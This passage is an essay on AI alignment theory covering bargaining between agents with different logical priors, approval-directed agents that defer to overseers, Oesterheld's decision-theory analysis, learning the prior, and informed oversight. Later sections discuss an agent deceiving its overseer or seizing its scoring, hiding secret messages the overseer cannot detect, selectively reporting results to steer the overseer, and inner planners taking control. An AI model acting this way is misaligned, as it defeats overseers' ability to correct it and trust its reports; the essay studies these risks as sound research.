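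The proof treats the weights as probabilities. A coin lands on Alice's side with probability w₁, in which case the world works as she believes and only her utility counts. Otherwise, Bob's beliefs and utility apply. The best policy for this imaginary world is also Pareto-optimal for Alice and Bob. The weights shift because, as the agent observes more, Bayes' rule changes the probability that the coin landed on Alice's side. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, the weights never shift, and the rule reduces to an older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, in which the agent maximises a fixed weighted sum of utilities.

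Critch prefers to interpret the agent as settling bets between its principals. The principals have to accept the shifting weights, or they will miss out on a bet that both would have liked. Critch and Russell add that the principals must remain willing to uphold the contract after its bets have been settled, which the paperclip maximizer refuses to do.

### Do shifting weights work for logical facts?

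The mathematics also works for a single digit. Two principals can write down their probabilities before anyone computes the digit, and the agent can treat its later calculation as an observation. In the smaller bargain, with p = 0.3, q = 0.7 and equal starting weights, if the digit is odd, making paperclips scores 0.3 × 10 = 3 and making staples scores 0.7 × 15 = 10.5, so the agent makes staples. If the digit is even, the agent makes paperclips. This policy is the swap both AIs wanted. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.3, the same formula leaves each AI with its own universe.

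With a shared probability of 0.7, however, equal weights still produce the full swap, which the paperclip maximizer would refuse. Critch lists among the limits of his result that a Pareto-optimal policy can leave a principal worse off than having no deal. The principals still have to bargain over the starting weights.

The theorem does not extend to logical facts in general, because its principals have complete probability distributions and can work out what every policy would be worth to them. A principal with limited computing power doesn't know all the consequences of its own beliefs, and it may have a thick prior, which takes in new results while the agent is still choosing a policy.

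The proof also assumes that an agent can choose its best action after one series of observations without considering what it would do after a different one. Omega violates this assumption by linking the odd and even cases. Critch calls his setting "Cartesian", meaning it puts a clear boundary between the agent and its environment, and considers this highly inappropriate for a machine that others can copy or simulate. He knew of no equivalent of this step of the proof for an agent inside its environment, but thought logical inductors might help.

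Another difficulty is that Critch assumes the principals know each other's beliefs and have no wish to revise their own. Two people can disagree about tomorrow's weather in this way, since neither can look it up. But either AI might be able to compute the digit, and once it shows the other the result, they have nothing left to bet on. An AI that had secretly computed the digit would win every bet it offered. If the staple maximizer suspects that p is 0.3 because its partner has a better algorithm, it should lower q, and the two will no longer make the full swap once q falls below 0.4.

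A principal with a bad prior can also lose most of its weight. Suppose two principals start with equal weights, and one assigns probability 0.9 to the true answers to three unrelated mathematical questions while the other assigns them 0.1. The first then has 729 times the weight of the second, even if neither cares about the questions. A principal that assigned probability 0 to a true answer would lose all its weight permanently. Each principal expected to benefit from these bets by its own prior, but early logical priors can be so noisy that I wouldn't want control of a joint AI to depend on them.

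### Merging before the facts are known

Dai gave a more realistic version of his problem in 2012. Two people are building an AI together and must decide whose goals it will serve. They don't yet know how powerful it will be or how efficiently it can achieve each goal. They could fix a weighted average of their utility functions now, but the weights may look wrong once they know these facts. Or they could program in both utility functions separately and let the AI choose the weights later using a formal bargaining rule.

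He drew a similar lesson for a single person with conflicting values. Perhaps you should keep the conflicting selves separate until you know more logical facts, whereas without logical uncertainty they should merge into one agent with a weighted average of their utilities. Someone replied that keeping them separate is the safe default anyway, since you shouldn't throw away information before you understand whether it matters.

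Waiting can lower what each person expects to get, though. Suppose the AI's resources can make 15 units of what one person wants, 10 units of what the other wants, or any mixture in proportion, and each person is equally likely to be the one who could get 15. If they fix equal weights now, the AI will put everything into the goal that yields 15, so each person expects 7.5 units. If they wait and then use the Nash solution, with nothing for either if they fail to agree, they divide the resources equally. One gets 7.5 units and the other gets 5, for an average of 6.25. Waiting lowers each person's expected amount by 1.25 units but guarantees that both get something.

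Ignorance can even make a merger possible. In another of Dai's 2008 examples, one AI gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and the other gets 1 if at least 60% becomes staples. A merged AI that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal had even a slightly better chance of success. If both AIs already know which goal that is, the AI with the other goal will refuse to merge. If they haven't worked it out, each may think it has about a 50% chance of getting what it wants and agree to merge.

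Dai's caution is most convincing when the people's priors differ, or when they can't yet tell what a given set of weights would lead to. If they share a prior they can calculate with, Harsanyi's theorem implies that no plan to wait can give both of them higher expected utility under that prior than the policy their fixed weights select.

### Sharing values and negotiating the rest

Nesov later proposed treating the different versions of one agent as separate parties. He compared an updateless agent's coordination with its other versions to cooperation between identical players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Such coordination becomes awkward when the versions differ in computing power or work on different problems. He suggested that, to a first approximation, the versions should share only a fixed definition of their values. They could use different decision algorithms and coordinate as unrelated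 agents would.

On this view, a self-modifying agent wouldn't have to pass on its logical prior for its successor to cooperate with it. The staple bargain offers some support, since its two parties can gain from a deal even if they have different priors and different values. But Nesov's proposal assumes that unrelated agents can cooperate in a wide range of situations. He said we know that they can. Dai replied that this seemed possible to him, but asked how anyone knew it.

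Nesov also wanted the values to guide an agent in worlds with unfamiliar physical laws, while still making it care about all the other situations it might have been in. He thought each requirement was fairly easy to meet alone, but he was "utterly confused" about how to meet both together. If the coin is logical, a successor that knows the digit is even will pay Omega only if its values still give some weight to the odd case. Someone has to choose that weight, and such weights would serve the same purpose as a logical prior.

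## What changes if the agent leaves the choice to an overseer?

The agent's overseer could choose those weights and keep revising them after the agent starts work. Christiano defended this in 2016, in an online discussion of a conversation between the researchers Jessica Taylor and Nate Soares. He started from the fact that many priors and decision theories are reflectively stable. Like the updateless agent with the false conjecture, an agent that begins with a wrong one will see no reason to change it.

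Christiano attributed to Yudkowsky the view that an agent should start with the right settings, or with some still unknown framework for handling its uncertainty about them. Christiano instead imagined an agent that reaches the right settings by deferring to humans, so its prior and decision theory can both be wrong until then. He called this a central advantage and said that nobody had offered a strong response.

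Suppose an agent that defers to an overseer is in the same position and meets Omega every day. It pays the $100 only while the overseer thinks it should. If the overseer trusts the bad estimate of 0.9 for a week and then finds the flaw in the method behind it, the agent loses $700 and stops paying. The overseer might never find the flaw, but the mistake doesn't have to be permanent.

### How an act-based agent chooses

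Christiano calls an agent *act-based* if it chooses each action based on what its overseer would think of it. An approval-directed agent takes the action the overseer would rate highest. An imitation learner does what the overseer would tell it to do, and a narrow value learner does what the overseer would prefer.

Suppose the overseer asks an approval-directed agent to paint all the cars pink. The agent treats the request as evidence about which steps the overseer would approve of, rather than adopting the goal of making every car pink. It predicts a rating for each step it could take next and takes the one with the highest rating. Getting cars painted counts in a step's favour, but the overseer would object to painting a stranger's car, so that step gets a low rating.

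An overseer can have preferences about an action at many levels. Someone supervising a chess program may think castling looks good, want to keep a bishop, want to win the game, and want the win to bring respect to the research team. An act-based agent attends to the narrow preferences, which are the ones closest to the action. Christiano admits that it is unclear where the important line between narrow and broad preferences lies.

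Christiano expects the approach to tolerate errors. An agent needs only a vague understanding of people to predict that its overseer would not approve of being killed or deceived. Even a fairly inaccurate model of the overseer will lead the agent to ask when in doubt, and the answers will improve the model. However, the agent has only as much foresight as its overseer, who has to be roughly its intellectual peer. Christiano thinks this is realistic because the overseer can use other AI systems and can take days to evaluate a decision that the agent made in seconds. He intends the arrangement to last only until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than it is now.

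Taylor gave another reason to prefer it. If designers try to extract a person's values from their behaviour and give those values to an agent, nothing will reveal a mistake in the extraction. The designers would have to find the right decision theory and the "one true prior", for logical as well as physical facts, on the first attempt. But they can check short-term predictions of what a person will do, so a somewhat wrong prior about people is probably harmless. Soares agreed that this was an advantage, and that predicting humans would probably be the best way to specify the goals of the first powerful systems.

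The natural objection to Christiano is that a wrong prior could do irreversible damage before the overseer corrects it. In a version he considered, we have already been surprised by ideas such as the argument that we may live in a simulation, or the problem of tiny chances of enormous rewards. More surprises may follow, so perhaps we should settle the philosophy first. Christiano granted that this has some merit, but replied that humans could mishandle such problems about as badly without AI. He thought the problems were urgent for AI design only if building an AI commits us for the long term.

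His reply is convincing for problems that people face anyway, but less so for problems that arise because the agent is a program. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, points out that anyone who can copy an agent's code can easily make it play against its own replica or against an accurate predictor.

### Two decision theories in one agent

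In Oesterheld's model, an approval-directed agent takes an action and the overseer then gives it a score. The score estimates how well the world has gone by the standard of some utility function U. The overseer can calculate it in two ways:

evidential score = E(U | a, o, e)

causal score = E(U | do(a), o, e).

Here a is the agent's action, o is what the overseer observes, and e is anything else the overseer knows about how to score. The expression do(a) means we suppose someone set the action from outside, so we can't infer anything from the action about what caused it. The agent has the same two options when it predicts its score. The system therefore contains two decision theories, the overseer's and the agent's, which can conflict.

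Oesterheld's worked case is Newcomb's problem, the standard version of the earlier choice between a closed box and a visible sum. The visible sum is $1,000. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor, who is right 90% of the time, expected the agent to take that box alone. By the evidential calculation, taking only the closed box is worth

0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000,

and taking both is worth

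0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000.

By the causal calculation, the contents are already fixed, so taking both is always worth $1,000 more.

If the overseer sees how much money the agent got, the score it gives depends only on the money, so the overseer's decision theory makes no difference. A causal agent takes both boxes because it expects $1,000 more that way, even if its overseer is an evidential decision theorist. Now suppose somebody secretly invests the money in things the overseer values, so the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. The score then depends on how the overseer evaluates that choice, and the agent picks the choice with the higher score.

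| Overseer sees | Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| the money | causal | either | both boxes |
| the money | evidential | either | closed box only |
| only the choice | either | causal | both boxes |
| only the choice | either | evidential | closed box only |

If a causal overseer sees only that the agent took both boxes, her honest estimate of its winnings is $101,000, because the closed box was probably empty. If she sees that it took only the closed box, her estimate is $900,000. Using these estimates as scores would reward the agent for leaving $1,000 behind. To get the behaviour she considers rational, she has to give scores that she knows are poor estimates of the winnings.

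The proof for the general case uses the law of total expectation. For an evidential agent and overseer, it gives

E(E(U | a, o, e) | a) = E(U | a).

The agent can't expect the overseer's extra information to move the estimate in any particular direction, so maximising the expected score is the same as maximising expected utility. Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer's decision theory to determine the agent's choices must have the overseer score each action before observing its results. That makes the scores less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. If the overseer sees both the action and its results, the designers need to align both decision theories.

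### Does the agent's own prior still matter?

Oesterheld does not discuss logical uncertainty and considers one decision at a time, though that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. But the same division applies to priors. Suppose an agent gives only a 0.005 probability to the digit being odd, as the hasty agent did earlier, while its overseer gives 0.5. The overseer scores policies before anyone computes the digit. Paying Omega scores 4,950 and refusing scores 0, so the agent chooses to pay, regardless of its own probability. If the overseer instead waits and uses the agent's winnings as the score, the agent relies on its own probability, values paying at −$49.50, and refuses.

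Even in the first case, the overseer has to score the policy, not the later act of handing over money. An overseer who already knows that the digit is even, and uses that knowledge to score, will give paying −100. An agent that defers to this overseer will refuse to pay, just as an updating agent would. Deferring protects the agent from its own bad prior, but the overseer must still decide whether to keep acting on early probabilities.

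The agent's prior also affects how it predicts scores. An overseer can rate only a small fraction of the actions an agent considers, so the agent has to extrapolate to the rest. Suppose the agent has two models of its overseer. In the first, the overseer started with a probability of 0.9 for the false conjecture, and in the second, 0.2. In both, the overseer pays Omega whenever the starting probability makes that the better policy. Once everyone has seen the counterexample, both models predict that the overseer will want to bet against the conjecture, so even a thousand ratings of straight bets can't distinguish them. When Omega arrives, paying is worth $80 under the first model and −$60 under the second, and the agent's own prior determines which model it trusts.

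### Replacing the machine's prior with a human one

Christiano proposed a way to deal with this in 2020. He was concerned with neural networks, which are trained to fit examples. Many functions fit any set of examples, and the training method favours some of them, perhaps because they are easier to find. That tendency acts as a prior, even though nobody chose it for that purpose. In a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah describes this prior as significantly worse than human priors.

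One might hope that a broad enough prior would correct itself. A *universal* prior P is one that never falls too far behind any computable prior Q, because for some constant c

P(x) > c × Q(x)

for every possible body of data x. With enough data, all universal priors therefore reach the same conclusions. But before that point, a universal prior may make its predictions through a better prior that it has found inside itself.

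Christiano illustrates this with an inefficient programming language in which you have to write each character ten times. A program that would normally take 500 characters takes 5,000. If an interpreter for a normal language takes 100 characters, or 1,000 with the repetitions, then the interpreter followed by the original 500-character program takes only 1,500. A prior that favours short programs will therefore favour using the interpreter.

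Christiano argues that something similar can happen with reasoning. A program that reasons about which worlds are likely has a better prior than a random choice of program, and it may be short. But it may also have its own aims, and could predict well while someone can check its predictions and do something harmful when nobody can. This resembles the earlier worry about strategic traders in a logical inductor. Christiano's answer is to give the outer system a prior so good that no program inside it can do better.

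His method, learning the prior, starts with a set D of questions with known answers and a set D\* of new questions. Normally, designers would fit a network to D and use it on D\*, so the network's prior would determine how the lessons of D carry over. In Christiano's method, human judgement determines this. The procedure searches for a set of background assumptions, Z, which might be a few pages of facts, models and rules of thumb. People judge how plausible Z is in itself, which gives Prior(Z). They also say how likely each answer y to a question x would be if Z were true. The best Z is the one with the highest value of

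log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

where the sum runs over the questions and answers in D. People then use this Z to answer a random sample of the questions in D\*, and a network learns to imitate their answers on the rest.

For logical facts, the questions could be about the outputs of various slow programs. Suppose people give a probability of 0.6 to one set of assumptions, A, and 0.01 to another, B. With A, they assign 0.7 to each correct answer, and with B, they assign 0.8. Each set's score is the natural logarithm of its prior probability plus the natural logarithms of the probabilities assigned to the correct answers. After 20 questions, A scores −7.64 and B scores −9.07, so A is ahead. After 40 questions, A scores −14.78 and B scores −13.53, so B is ahead. The human prior determines how much evidence B needs, and no person has to study all the data at once.

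*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, a simplified account of the method, calls it more of a research proposal than an algorithm because many serious questions remain open.

A reader asked whether the strange prior returns indirectly, since a neural network still predicts the human answers. Christiano replied that a network's prior matters much less when its training questions are drawn at random from the same pool as the questions it will face later. Another reader pointed out that this guarantees good answers only on average. A network with a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering any given question catastrophically has a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers to 1,000 training questions, but a 63% chance of giving at least one to the next 10,000 questions. Christiano agreed that such rare failures need a separate remedy. He thought the method still helped because, without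 human judgements about D\*, designers wouldn't know which answers to train the network to give.

A later commenter asked how a system with a dangerous prior could be trusted to learn a safe one. Any program with enough influence to distort the first prior would also have a reason to distort the second and make the result look harmless to inspectors. This is a serious problem because the method still uses ordinary networks to search for Z.

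### Can people judge a whole library of assumptions?

A few pages of assumptions will not be enough for an agent that knows more than any person. Christiano suggested that Z could be as large as a library. Two AI systems could debate what Z implies about a particular question, quoting short passages, and a person could judge the debate without reading the rest. But people also need to judge how plausible the whole library is.

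*Notes on Learning the Prior* examines this problem, drawing on work by Geoffrey Irving, Shah and Evan Hubinger in 2022. If Prior(Z) is the probability that every statement in Z is true, one statement that is certainly false makes it zero. A thousand independent statements, each 99% likely, have only about a 0.004% probability of all being true. If the thousand statements said the same thing in different words, the probability would be 99%. Prior(Z) therefore depends on how the statements are related, but people can consider only a few at a time.

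Irving had hoped that judgements about small groups of statements might be enough. *Notes on Learning the Prior* gives a counterexample with a fair four-sided die. Consider these two sets of three claims about a roll:

| First claim | Second claim | Third claim | Chance that any given pair is true | Chance that all three are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 or 3 | 1 or 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 or 2 | 1 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 1/4 | 0 |

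Someone who looks only at single claims and pairs can't distinguish the two sets, and a dishonest debater could use those numbers to defend the second set. Looking at larger groups doesn't remove the problem, since similar counterexamples exist for groups of any size.

Irving also found a reason to doubt the helpful assumption that each statement depends on only a few others. A language model can move in tiny steps from a sentence about huskies to one about ripe tomatoes. Neighbouring sentences along the way say nearly the same thing, so each one may be closely related to a great many others. Irving and Shah concluded that researchers would need to understand where judgements about small groups of statements fail, so they could allow a margin for error.

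About a year after his original proposal, Christiano had come to think that Z would have to reflect the structure of an ordinary trained network. Irving also thought that Z would probably be something like the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If so, people would have to understand those numbers well enough to judge them, and learning the prior might become a way of interpreting networks.

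Shah thought that solving the problem of hidden aims might remove the danger from bad priors, in which case designers might not need human-like priors. He also noted that rewarding an AI for generalising as people do doesn't ensure that it will generalise that way.

### Inferring the prior from behaviour

Another participant in the 2016 discussion wanted to infer a person's values and logical prior together, without asking for either. Suppose someone reads a trial that favours conventional medicine and still takes a homeopathic pill. They might value homeopathy for its own sake, or they might value their health but have a poor logical prior, so they haven't yet worked out what the trial implies. If they switch to the conventional pill after more thought, the second explanation fits better.

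The participant recognised that a sufficiently odd logical prior can explain any hasty choice, so a procedure that is free to adjust both the prior and the values may fit a person's behaviour perfectly and still get both wrong. Christiano also asked how the procedure would deal with a committee that hadn't yet reached a sensible compromise. He didn't see how the members' decisions could reveal what they would agree on after reflection, unless the procedure predicted the reflection itself. Asking the overseer directly is slower, but it can distinguish between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well.

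### Does predicting a planner require a theory of planning?

Soares doubted that designers could avoid decision theory by having an agent predict humans. As Taylor reports his argument, simulating a whole human brain would take too much computing, so a predictor will more likely work out what the person wants and then plan towards the same end. To plan well, it needs some way of handling decision theory and logical uncertainty. If its designers don't understand how it does this, they have little reason to trust its predictions.

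One participant replied that people predict one another without detailed models of each other's brains, and that a learning system could do the same. On this view, the system could predict planners without having planning built in, just as it can predict the weather without having weather built in.

Taylor thought this was more plausible for a minute of human thought than for two weeks of it. To predict someone's answer to a hard mathematical question, a predictor may have to break the question into parts and decide which ones to focus on. A predictor that can do this is planning about as competently as the person. It might also plan very well but be only fairly good at recognising what the person wants, and so occasionally produce an excellent plan for the wrong goal. If the person is writing a paper on decision theory, the predictor may need a good decision theory too. Taylor accepted that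 a network could learn to plan without anyone understanding how, but doubted that the result would be safe. She was trying to give the strongest version of Soares's argument, and it did not fully convince her.

Christiano agreed that a good predictor of people probably contains something that makes plans, and that building one is as dangerous as building any other general AI. But he thought the wrong decision theory was a mild failure, and that a design that couldn't survive it would never survive a predictor actively trying to cause harm. If a model predicts people badly because of its decision theory, a similar model with a better decision theory will predict them more accurately. Once the system has examples where their predictions differ, it will use the better model.

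Taylor worried about how many models this would require. If predictors can differ in 30 independent yes-or-no respects, there are more than a billion combinations but only 30 individual corrections. She therefore wanted a system that corrects any predictable bias, even if none of its models is right in every respect.

Christiano's reply works when examples that separate two models appear early and are easy to get. Logical muggings may not provide such examples, as the case of the false conjecture shows. The overseer can supply one by answering a question about Omega before Omega arrives, but only if somebody thinks to ask it.

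### Learning the wrong generalisation

Yudkowsky objects that an agent might learn too simple a theory of its overseer. From many examples, it could conclude that the overseer approves of whatever maximises expected utility, but assume a utility function, a prior and a treatment of counterfactuals that the overseer doesn't share. It might then predict that the overseer would approve of an action that kills the overseer.

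Christiano called this a comically bad prediction of a human, and thought an agent should easily notice that it was wrong or at least uncertain. He acknowledged that it may look so obviously bad to us only because we are humans predicting humans.

The researcher Ryan Carey thought Christiano might be right about an agent that picks typical human actions. But an agent that searches for the action with the highest predicted approval is likely to find actions whose approval it overestimates, including strange ones that no person ever considered. A small error in the learned prior could then have a large effect, because the search would favor the decisions where that error matters most.

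Christiano thought how easy it is to learn such things was an empirical question. Yudkowsky worried that nobody could answer it before it mattered. If simple systems generalised badly, Christiano might expect better predictors to fix the problem. If they generalised well, Yudkowsky might say the test questions were too similar to the training questions. An agent can reduce the danger by consulting the overseer whenever its plausible models disagree. This is a good safeguard for the two models of the false conjecture, but it can't help if every model the agent considers contains the same mistake.

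### Facts the overseer doesn't know

Oesterheld assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows, a condition taken from Christiano's work on adequate oversight. This condition will be hard to satisfy for powerful agents, because they will work out many logical facts that no person has.

Suppose the agent has calculated that a digit of pi is even, and someone offers it an ordinary bet on that digit. An overseer who doesn't know the digit rates both sides equally, so the agent does better if it shows the overseer its calculation first. But if Omega then offers a counterfactual bet on the same digit, the overseer will already know the digit is even and may no longer approve of paying.

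The overseer therefore faces the same two bets as an agent with a thin prior. They could approve a policy for Omega before they look at the calculation, or remember that they once considered the digit a fair coin. This is easy for one digit, but much harder for a theorem that has changed how they think about a whole area of mathematics.

An agent that reports results to a human overseer also chooses which ones to report, so it might steer the overseer's beliefs, much as someone can steer a simple Bayesian by choosing which theorems to tell it. A human may be harder to steer, but nobody has shown that people can't be steered this way.

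Sometimes an overseer can't judge an action even after seeing it. In Christiano's example, an overseer may strongly object to outputs that contain secret messages but be unable to distinguish them from random outputs. The agent that produced the output may know the difference. Training the agent to predict the overseer's ratings does not solve this, because the overseer gives those ratings without detecting the message. Christiano called this problem informed oversight and considered solving it an essential step towards an efficient agent that does what people want.

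His general answer is to give overseers AI assistants that help them understand what an agent is doing. This could narrow the gap considerably, but the assistants have their own priors and choose what to report.

### What keeps a self-modifying agent deferring?

Designers also have to get deference right from the start. Relying on it means they don't have to find the correct logical prior first, but the agent must still consult its overseer after rewriting itself many times.

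An act-based agent treats rewriting its program like any other action and does it only if it predicts that the overseer would approve. Most overseers would reject a successor that no longer consulted them, so an agent that predicts this correctly will keep deferring. It does not have to value deference as a long-term goal or prove that its successor's prior is correct.

The result depends on what counts as approval for the agent. If its only goal is to receive high scores, it has a reason to deceive the overseer or take over the scoring, like the chess program that sets its own utility to the maximum. IssaRice raises this worry in *Possibility of act-based agents*, a page on a personal wiki, asking whether an agent that maximises approval is just an ordinary goal-directed agent. A safer agent judges an action by what its present overseer would think of it if they understood it, including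 any deception involved. It rejects deceptive plans because the overseer would object to them. But this again depends on whether the agent can predict the overseer well and whether the overseer can understand the plan.

IssaRice also worries that if the best way to predict an overseer is to create something that plans, the planner may eventually take control from the act-based agent around it. This worry is more pressing because Christiano himself argues, in his work on priors, that a system with a worse prior than the programs inside it is inherently unstable, since those programs will tend to take over. An agent that defers can start with a wrong prior, but perhaps not one so poor that something inside the agent can easily beat it.

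An overseer can also give up control deliberately. Suppose the agent tells the overseer that Omega will soon arrive with a logical coin, and that a successor bound to pay is worth $4,950. The overseer may reasonably approve a commitment that covers this one digit. If the agent then proposes a successor that will use the overseer's current prior in every future mugging, the same calculation may seem to favour it. Approving that successor would make the overseer's own mistakes about mathematics as permanent as the agent's would have been.

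## How long can the choice be left open?

An overseer who has doubts about such a successor can refuse it for now and decide later. Christiano thinks people could put off such decisions for a very long time, but Dai thinks competition may force them to decide much sooner.

They discussed this in the comments on *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013), some years after the post appeared. In the post, a stranger asks for $5 and promises to use it to save an unimaginably large number of lives. To avoid paying everyone who says this, an agent has to give the claim a probability about as small as the number is large. But then even seeing the stranger split the sky open wouldn't convince it, and neither would any other evidence it could take in over a human lifetime.

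Yudkowsky responded that a reasoner with limited computing power should sometimes revise its prior as well as update on evidence. Suppose you gave a claim a prior of 10^(−100), then saw evidence that favoured it by 10^10 to 1. Bayes' rule would take you to about 10^(−90). Yudkowsky would ask whether the evidence was weaker than it looked, and whether 10^(−100) had been a mistake. People do something similar in mathematics. You might give a theorem a 50% probability, see a lemma that raises it to 91%, and conclude that you had misjudged what your own axioms implied. He conceded that he hadn't fully specified how an AI would do this. He also noted that somebody will eventually have to build an actual prior into a self-improving AI.

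### Centuries of thinking

Christiano thought people could build act-based agents without answering such questions first. Dai agreed that these agents need fewer confident answers. But people would still need the answers eventually, so he asked how long act-based agents would let them wait.

Christiano's best guess was that humanity could think for many centuries at its current rate before errors about these questions became very harmful. He saw no serious candidates for a critical choice that had to be made early. He estimated that all these issues together might make a 5% difference to the expected value of the future over the next few hundred years of thinking, but he called the 5% "a pretty unstable estimate" and the timescale a wild guess. He also expected technology to keep changing. He thought 200 years of thinking at that rate would bring 5 to 10 more doublings of the economy, making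 it 32 to about 1,000 times as large. He accepted that this could eventually make a philosophical error catastrophic.

These figures are in subjective time, which measures how much thinking gets done. If AI systems did most of the thinking and society ran twenty times as fast, 200 subjective years would take ten calendar years. AI systems already do part of the work of AI research under human direction, so subjective and calendar time could diverge early. A human overseer would still think at human speed.

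Dai doubted that philosophical errors had done only minor harm so far. Countries built large nuclear arsenals without enough safeguards, perhaps partly because they were wrong about how much concern they owed to distant strangers and future people. Christiano replied that better philosophy would have reduced the nuclear danger only very slightly, and that more peace and stability would have reduced it far more.

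He took the same view of logical priors. Commenting on Garrabrant's discussion of Son of X, he agreed that using a thick prior in the short term has a disadvantage, but he thought it much more urgent to ensure that powerful systems can search for plans and learn from data without turning against their makers. Those problems seemed to him far more likely to kill us by default. Every approach he knew of probably has to solve them, and progress on decision theory or thin priors doesn't make them much easier. Before anyone did more work on thin priors, he wanted a clear account of what goes wrong if an act-based AI simply uses causal decision theory.

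Daniel Dewey, who led the Open Philanthropy Project's work on technical AI safety, was similarly doubtful in 2017. He gave about a 10% chance that MIRI's research on decision theory, logical uncertainty and related topics would, if it matured, significantly help people build aligned AI. His main alternative was training systems to reason in ways people approve of. Soares answered that any system that reasons realistically about the world will face logical uncertainty, and that designers who don't understand how it handles that uncertainty will have to rely on guesswork. This is a good reason to study logical priors early, but it doesn't show that anyone has to choose one early.

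### Competition with agents that don't wait

Dai worried mainly that agents that defer to people would have to compete with agents that don't. Depending on people could make the deferential agents weaker at something crucial, such as warfare, cooperation, self-improvement or space travel. Even if they were safe, he wasn't optimistic that they would win in the long run.

Christiano didn't see why an approval-directed agent would be at a serious disadvantage, although he thought an imitation learner would be by default. The approval-directed agent's makers might be able to collect the human judgements it needs in advance. Even if they couldn't, he thought an overhead below 1% would be tolerable. It would become a problem if the arrangement lasted long enough, but slowly enough that a more capable civilisation could take its time dealing with it.

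The arithmetic supports him if the overhead is that small. Suppose deferring reduces an agent's growth rate by 1%. By the time its rivals have doubled their resources ten times, the agent has doubled its own 9.9 times and has about 7% less than they do. If deferring reduces the growth rate by 10%, the agent ends up with half as much as its rivals over the same period. But even a small average delay can be fatal if a war or a negotiation ends before the overseer has answered.

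In a later discussion, Christiano used a simple model to argue that such problems shouldn't greatly change the value of work on AI control (getting AI systems to do what their operators want). In the model, P₁ is the probability that the world learns to coordinate before it builds AI that would be catastrophic without control, and P₂ is the probability that it does so before the next destructive technology or philosophical hurdle. Solving control is worth 1 − P₁ if no such hurdle follows, and P₂ − P₁ if one does. Christiano argued that the second value is at least half the first. For example, if P₁ is 20% and P₂ is 60%, the hurdle reduces the value of control from 80 percentage points to 40.

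Dai thought the factor of one half was much too optimistic. If P₂ were only 30%, control would be worth 10 points. He also thought that philosophical hurdles differ from technologies that could destroy everything, which nearly every AI wants to prevent. With a philosophical hurdle, if some AIs have to wait while slow humans work out how to merge or improve themselves safely, the others gain by going ahead. Another participant replied that unaligned AIs may also have values that are hard to work out, so some of them would have to wait too.

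Dai's objection seems right about deals over logical coins. Once one side has computed the coin's outcome, the other can't reopen the bargain by thinking longer. But an AI that agrees quickly relies on noisy probabilities, and two hasty AIs can also commit to incompatible demands.

### Which decisions fix a prior?

Christiano judged urgency by whether an AI has to make a critical choice that depends on the answer. For a logical prior, a choice is critical if the agent must keep acting on its old probabilities afterward, even if the agent or its overseer changes its mind.

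| Decision | Does it fix the prior? | Lost by deciding late | Lost by deciding early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding promise to another agent | yes, for the facts it covers | the deal, if someone else takes it or computes the coin | payments at odds the agent later rejects |
| Irreversible rewrite as a strictly updateless agent | yes, for everything learned later | rewards tied to facts computed in the meantime | repeated losses from any bad estimate |
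| Giving up oversight | yes, unless the agent can revise its own prior | speed, and perhaps the contest with rivals | any correction the overseer would have made |
| Straight bet | no | the chance to bet | at most the stake |
| Deploying an agent that still defers | no | the agent's help | damage done before a correction |

A promise fixes the prior only for the facts it covers, so overseers can accept some small deals without settling the general question. The last row has an exception, because Christiano's work on priors implies that an agent with a bad enough prior may contain a planner that takes control before anyone can correct it.

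Calculating a digit can remove an option as surely as a promise can, even though it doesn't fix a prior. An agent that keeps proving theorems for a century before choosing will have far fewer logical coins left. It could keep a copy of its early probabilities, much as Demski's policy selection uses prices from an early day, but the copy doesn't help with a partner who wants a binding promise before anyone knows the answer.

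Dai named coalitions and self-improvement as two areas where AIs may face urgent philosophical problems. In Dai's example, A, B and C each own a third of the universe. A and B can destroy C if they join forces, and C can't join with anyone. An AI that couldn't agree to terms until its overseer had chosen a prior would be in much the same position as C.

Christiano suggested a simple deal that leaves most questions open. A and B build a joint agent to secure resources, and later toss a coin to decide which of them controls those resources. They can bargain again before the toss, when they understand bargaining better. Dai objected that the coin treats them unequally. If A's utility is proportional to its resources, an even chance of everything is as good as a certain half. If B's utility rises with the logarithm of its resources, B would much rather have the certain half. Making the toss the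 fallback if talks fail would therefore give A a stronger bargaining position. Christiano answered that A could make risky bets anyway, until it had either lost everything or gained enough to win a war.

One proposal in the same discussion would keep almost everything open. An AI would protect a group of people in a secure place for a hundred years while they thought, then follow their instructions. They could settle some questions and leave the rest for another century. Dai thought perhaps 10,000 of the sanest and most philosophically able people could give a reasonable answer in that time. He was less confident that the AI could keep them secure, or that it could improve itself and join coalitions in the meantime without making serious mistakes.

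Someone else pointed out that people might discover a new principle of decision-making that the AI couldn't understand, because its designers hadn't known about it. The reply was that the AI could aim to do what people want today, which might include letting a better design replace it. A strictly updateless AI might not allow this, since it would judge the new design by the prior that people wanted to replace.

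### Systems that correct their own philosophy

Dai's own idea was to build AI systems that can correct their own philosophical errors, as people can. Such a system could discover that its way of assigning logical probabilities was bad and adopt a better one, even if its overseer never noticed the problem. Unlike the open-minded agents of Macé and colleagues, it would also have to judge whether a new principle was an improvement.

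Ideally, the system's designers would first understand how people reason about philosophy and how they ought to. Dai thought time pressure might force them to settle for something worse, such as training the system on examples of human philosophical reasoning. He believed such a system could go wrong in many ways, and considered the idea a "long shot".

His doubts come from how little anyone knows about philosophical progress. Without experiments or proofs to test ideas, people's views tend to drift apart. He estimated that understanding the process well enough would take many decades, even after someone found a workable approach. As one example, he said that people are still confused about what priors are or should be, long after the idea was first proposed. A system trained on human examples would therefore learn from people who hadn't settled the question it needed to answer.

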